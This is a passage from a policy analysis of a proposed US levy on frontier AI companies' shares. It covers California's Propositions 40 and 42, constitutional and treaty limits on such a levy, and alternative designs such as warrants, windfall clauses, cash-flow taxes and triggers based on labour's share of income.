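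The American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that the ban would not work. It points out that the fund's directors would share the same goals and tend to vote the same way, so it is unclear how anyone could enforce the ban. It also compares the arrangement to interlocking directorates, in which one person serves on the boards of two competitors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law, prohibits these. The comparison is fair for directors, but the Forum goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index funds routinely own shares in competing companies.

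Softer competition would hurt customers even if it made AI safer, because a fund that owned half of every laboratory would benefit if they all charged more. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the fund coordinate safety tests and the pace of research but not prices. Gan thinks competition policy could distinguish between these kinds of coordination, but warns that this does not prove an exemption would be harmless.

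The companies already cooperate on safety to some extent. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings about standards. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it to reduce risk only through better safety work, without slowing the race.

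Public ownership would also give the government a financial reason to favor faster AI development. If a slowdown reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by a fifth, its 5% yearly payout would fall by $70 billion, or about $210 per person. The public would also bear most of the harm from a disaster, so its representatives should be willing to give up more profit for safety than private owners would. But voters would notice a smaller payment immediately and might never know that a slowdown had prevented an accident.

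Congress could instead limit the pace of research by law. In Gan's model, a rule binding every laboratory would slow the race just as much whether or not the government owned any shares, and a government without shares would lose no dividends by enforcing it.

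## Whether a government can bind itself to levy only once

Minutes before the polls closed on 3 November, leaders of the union behind Proposition 40 expected to lose and promised to try again in 2028 if California's legislature "fails to deliver a real solution" for health care funding. The union's president, Dave Regan, called this "our plan," according to Hwang.

Voters rejected the first tax, so a tax in 2028 would not break the promise to levy only once. But the plan shows why owners doubted that promise, since a shortage of money for health care can return in any year. The rate was also negotiable. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that in June the union offered to cut it from 5% to 2% but could not reach a deal with the governor.

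### California's ban on wealth taxes

The same ballot included Proposition 42, which amends the state constitution to ban new taxes on financial and business assets. The Associated Press called the result on 13 November, when the measure led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). The state has until 11 December to certify the count (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026).

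*The Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act of 2026*, which GrowSF reproduces in full, bars any state law or constitutional provision enacted since the start of 2026 from taxing the ownership or control of personal property, including shares, business interests and intellectual property. It exempts real estate and any tax the state already collected in 2025. A 5% tax on founders' shares would break this rule, and a Californian copy of Senator Sanders's bill probably would too.

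A second rule forbids taxing people for what they did, or where they lived, before the tax took effect. Proposition 40 depended on a residence date ten months before the vote. Under the new rule, a billionaire could wait for the result and still have a few weeks to leave. The legislature may tax retroactively by up to a year in a declared emergency, but the ban on taxing assets still applies.

Proposition 42 restricts legislators more than it restricts the union. The Tax Foundation, a research group critical of wealth taxes, points out that the constitution already capped taxes on assets such as shares at 0.4%. Legislators could in principle have passed an annual wealth tax below that cap, but now they can't. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) observe in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that this also stops Democrats who wanted a better-drafted version of Proposition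 40. The union needed a constitutional amendment in 2026 anyway to get past the cap. In 2028 it could propose another and add a few lines repealing Proposition 42.

Voters could approve that by a simple majority. Proposition 42 also tries to restrict later constitutional amendments, but a new amendment can repeal an old one, so this clause would matter mainly if the new amendment's drafters forgot to repeal it. The measure would have failed if a little over 1.3% of voters had switched sides. However, Wesley Hussey, a political scientist quoted by ABC News, doubts that the left will see such a favourable electorate again soon. Billionaires also put $159 million into the campaign for Proposition 42, according to Yu and colleagues, and could pay for another campaign.

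Proposition 42 could also be challenged in court, because Californians can amend their constitution by initiative but can't use one to make changes so large that they amount to a revision. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court blocked a broader tax limit for this reason in 2024. The argument looks weaker against Proposition 42, which bans one kind of tax rather than restricting how the legislature raises taxes in general.

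If voters leave it in place, Proposition 42 commits the state never to levy, which goes further than a promise to levy only once. It has no effect on Congress.

### What the US Constitution would prevent

Congress can't bind a later Congress with an ordinary law. The Senate bill doesn't promise never to repeat the levy, and even if it did, a later majority could repeal the promise and impose a second levy in the same act. A constitutional amendment like the one Altman suggested would be a real obstacle, but it would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Without one, companies would have to rely on limits already in the Constitution.

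The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a law blog post published two weeks before Sanders introduced the bill, argues that seizing half of a company's stock is a taking even if Sanders calls it a tax. If that label were enough to avoid paying, the government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights.

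Ordinary taxes don't count as takings, because otherwise the government would have to give back everything it collected. It is less clear whether a tax collected in property is a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and they think company shares can be treated the same way.

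*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakens that argument. To support prices, the federal government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking. When the government cited the oyster case, the Court replied that wild oysters had belonged to the state, while the growers had produced the raisins through their labour. Shares in OpenAI look much more like the raisins, though the Senate bill's finding that AI is "a public resource" could help supporters compare AI to the oysters.

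*Horne* doesn't settle the question, because the raisin programme was not a tax. The bill also makes companies issue new shares, so the government would not seize existing ones, which the Volokh Conspiracy post could not take into account. Still, a court might care more that the owners lose half their votes and half their company's value.

A levy in cash would be legally safer than one in shares. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier. Four justices called this a taking, but the other five thought that a general duty to pay money was not one. However, OpenAI would find a cash levy the hardest kind to pay. If the courts ruled that a levy in shares was a taking, the government would owe the companies roughly what the shares were worth, which would defeat the purpose of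 the levy.

Eastern won because one of those five, Anthony Kennedy, thought the law reached too far into the past. The company had left coal mining in 1965, and Congress passed the law in 1992. Courts usually uphold laws that reach back a shorter time. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an estate had bought shares and resold them at a loss to an employees' plan, purely to claim a deduction that Congress had drafted too broadly. Congress retroactively withdrew the deduction a year later, which cost the estate about $2.5 million. The Supreme Court allowed it. A levy enacted in 2027 could therefore probably use a valuation date in 2026, but a date several years earlier would be much riskier.

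The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or companies without a trial. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law under this ban because it stopped one electricity company, Consolidated Edison, from passing on the cost of a nuclear plant's shutdown to its customers. The Senate bill names no company and applies to anyone above its revenue threshold, so a similar challenge would probably fail. But its drafters took an unnecessary risk by including a finding that a few "oligarchs have essentially stolen" other people's work, which makes the levy sound like a punishment.

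### Whether calling the levy an excise helps

The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax so that each state's share of the revenue matches its share of the population (TaxProf Blog, *Schizer & Calabresi*). West Virginia, with about 0.5% of the population, would have to supply about $35 billion of a $7 trillion levy despite having no frontier AI companies. Apportionment would make the levy unworkable in its present form. *Wealth Taxes Under the Constitution* (Schizer and Calabresi 2025) argues that a wealth tax is direct. Glogower (2024) thinks that the rule was never meant to obstruct the taxing power in this way and that the Supreme Court should return to a narrow reading of it.

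In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax, passed in 2017, on profits that American-owned foreign companies had kept since 1986. Charles and Kathleen Moore, who owed about $15,000, objected that they had never received any of the money. The Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, because the company itself had earned the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. The Court did not decide whether Congress can tax gains that nobody has yet realised, as the Washington Examiner's *Where's the line?* observes. The decision gives the Senate bill little support, because the bill's levy doesn't depend on income.

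The bill's drafters call the levy an excise, a tax on an activity or a transaction. Excises need no apportionment and only have to follow the same rules in every state. The label won't decide whether the levy needs apportionment, because courts look at what a tax does. Tax Foundation's *Constitutional Flaws of California's Proposed Wealth Tax* (2026) dismisses the same label on Proposition 40 as irrelevant.

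Supporters can argue that the levy is an excise because a company would owe it for doing AI business. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* finds that the Court has generally read "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly when a tax could be either. Opponents can answer that taking half of a company's equity is a tax on what its owners have, and that the AI business only identifies which owners are taxed.

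The clause on later share issues, which makes the levy recur, is the part most likely to survive this challenge, because issuing a share is clearly a transaction.

Congress could prepare for a loss in court. In *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage suggest adding a fallback that would turn the tax into an apportioned one and send extra money to poorer states. The Senate bill has no fallback. The excise label also would not help against the argument that the levy is a taking.

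These limits apply in the same way to a first levy and a second. If the Supreme Court upheld the first one, Congress could repeat it with more confidence.

### Foreign shareholders

Some foreign investors have extra protection. The United States has signed investment treaties with about 40 countries, and several of its trade agreements contain similar protections. Under the agreement with Singapore, for example, a Singaporean fund that owned shares in Anthropic could ask international arbitrators for compensation if it thought a levy was an expropriation. It would first have to ask the two countries' tax authorities whether the levy was an expropriation, and if they agreed within six months that it was not, the claim could not proceed.

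The fund might also lose, as Burlington did when it argued that Ecuador's 99% tax was an expropriation. Coverage is incomplete, since Japan, where OpenAI's large shareholder SoftBank is based, has no such treaty with the United States. American founders and pension funds can't use these treaties.

Treaties are harder to escape than ordinary laws. Many American investment treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten years after either country withdraws, so they are a useful model of commitment, but they cover too few shareholders to restrain Congress much.

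### Designs that rely less on a promise

A government could instead choose a tax that does less damage if investors doubt its promises.

One option is a small yearly tax payable in shares. It is supposed to recur, so collecting it again breaks no promise. The earlier investment, which pays $10 a year, is worth $100 with no tax and $80 with a 5% yearly chance of a 50% levy that can recur. A 2.5% tax every year, the rate Altman proposed, also reduces it to $80. At 1% a year, it is worth about $91. Owners should therefore prefer a 1% tax to the threat of a levy, provided the tax replaces that threat. If they face both, the investment is worth only $74.

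A cash-flow tax does less to discourage investment. The company pays tax on the money it receives, but deducts the full amount of each investment as soon as it spends the money. Suppose the rate is 50% and a project costs $100 and returns $130. The deduction saves $50 at the start, so the owners put in only $50. They keep $65 after tax, which is still a 30% return. Because the rate of return is the same before and after tax, the tax doesn't stop any project that was worth doing.

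When a government introduces a cash-flow tax, it also collects something very like a one-time levy, because companies pay tax on the income from old data centres and models but can't deduct what they spent on them before the tax began. They can deduct spending on new projects.

But the rate has to stay the same. If the company deducts its $100 at 20% and a later government raises the rate to 50%, the owners put in $80 and get back $65. The government also has to refund losses, or at least let companies carry them forward with interest. At a rate of 25%, a refund on OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2.7 billion, and voters might not like paying it. Norway refunds losses under its special tax on oil, which has worked as a cash-flow tax since 2022. This helps explain why companies still invest there at a total tax rate of 78%.

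Warrants fix the public's claim at the start. A warrant is a right to buy new shares later at a set price. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 billion each, and the public receives warrants for 25 new shares at $20 billion each. If the company's value never exceeds $2,000 billion, the warrants are worthless. If its value rises to $5,000 billion, the public pays $500 billion for shares worth $1,100 billion and gains $600 billion. The existing owners' shares are then worth $4,400 billion instead of $5,000 billion.

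Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't make the warrants more valuable, so this design wouldn't double the cost of raising money, as the Senate bill would. It still takes a fifth of any gain above the set price. To take only excess returns, the contract could raise that price each year by the return investors require. The US government has profited from warrants before. It received some from Chrysler for guaranteeing the carmaker's loans in 1980 and sold them three years later for $311 million.

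If Congress simply demanded warrants, companies could call that a taking too. If it bargained for them, it would have a contract and could owe damages for breaking it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. But courts don't read a contract as limiting the power to tax unless its terms are unmistakable, so companies would need an explicit promise of compensation to protect themselves against a further levy.

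The windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues modelled as a way to slow a race, is a promise by companies, not the government. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* and measured profits as a share of world output. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $1.5 trillion would give away about $71 billion, less than 5% of its profits.

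Such a pledge by companies should hardly affect investment today, but it doesn't restrain the government, since Congress could still levy the companies that signed. Companies might sign anyway in the hope of making a levy look unnecessary.

The table compares these designs with a contingent levy.

| Design | Effect on new investment | What officials must measure | What a later government could do |
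|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent levy | Discourages projects whose success could trigger it | The trigger, and the company's value if it pays in cash | Change the trigger, or levy without it, by ordinary law |
| Warrants | Takes part of very large gains | Nothing, once the contract fixes the number and price of the shares | Add a levy; cancelling agreed terms could mean paying damages |
| Windfall clause | Very little until profits are enormous | Profits and world output | Add a levy, since the pledge binds only companies |
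| Small yearly tax in shares | Raises the return investors need by about the tax rate | Only which companies are large enough to owe it | Raise the rate by ordinary law |
| Cash-flow tax | Little, if the rate is stable and losses earn refunds | Cash received and spent | Raise the rate after companies have taken their deductions |

A cash-flow tax looks best for investment, and warrants look hardest to change. Under a cash-flow tax or a yearly tax, a government that wants more money can raise the rate slightly. It might be tempted to do this more often than to impose a second 50% levy, but each increase would do much less harm.

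### Triggers for a contingent levy

Congress would debate a contingent levy before the event that triggers it, so owners would have less chance to delay the tax afterward than they did with the levies Eichengreen studied. A government may also be more likely to keep to a published trigger than to a promised end date, as the UK has with the Energy Profits Levy.

The table tests three possible AI triggers against Eichengreen's three conditions and a fourth, that the companies don't control the trigger either.

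| Trigger | Can people anticipate it? | Can outsiders verify it? | Is it beyond the government's control? | Is it beyond the companies' control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value above a set level | Yes | Yes, if the company is listed | Partly | Partly |
| Profits above a set level | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly | No |
| Labour's share of income below a set level | Yes | Yes, but slowly and with revisions | Partly | Almost entirely |

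A trigger based on market value is easy to check but can produce a contradiction. Suppose a company would be worth $6 trillion without a levy, and a 50% levy applies as soon as its value reaches $5 trillion. If investors expect the levy, they will pay only $3 trillion for the company. But at $3 trillion the levy doesn't apply, so the company should be worth $6 trillion, at which point the levy does apply, and no share price is consistent with the rule. Congress could avoid this by applying the 50% levy only to the value above $5 trillion. The owners would then keep $5.5 trillion, which is still above the trigger. The government also influences market value through export licences, contracts and orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

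A profit trigger avoids that contradiction but is easy to dodge. If a company worth $2 trillion faced a 50% levy once its profits reached $100 billion, crossing that threshold would cost its owners $1 trillion. If it were heading for profits of $105 billion, it could spend another $6 billion on research and owe no levy. Averaging profits over several years would make dodging the levy more expensive but still worthwhile. A levy that rose gradually with profits would remove most of the incentive to dodge it.

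Labour's share of income is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners. No single company can change it much, so if it triggered the levy, a laboratory would gain nothing by hiding a successful model. This trigger also fits one of the main reasons for a levy. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, labour keeps a stable share of income as long as AI remains a tool that people use, but once AI can do every essential task alone, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots. Labour's share could therefore distinguish a merely profitable AI industry from one that had replaced most workers.

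A trigger based on labour's share of income also has weaknesses. Labour's share of American business income fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in the early 2010s, before modern AI, so the threshold would have to be low enough that a fall of that size would not trigger the levy. The government also compiles the figures, which creates a risk of interference. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and a levy worth trillions of dollars would give both politicians and companies a much stronger reason to interfere. An independent panel using several published measures over two or three years would be harder to manipulate.

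Congress couldn't tell from a fall in labour's share which companies had caused it, so the law would need a separate rule for who pays. Like any levy triggered by AI's success, this one would be especially costly for investors. The law would have to state whether the levy could be triggered more than once. If labour's share stayed low for decades, a levy charged every year would be an annual wealth tax, while one charged only once would leave Congress with the same reason to levy again.
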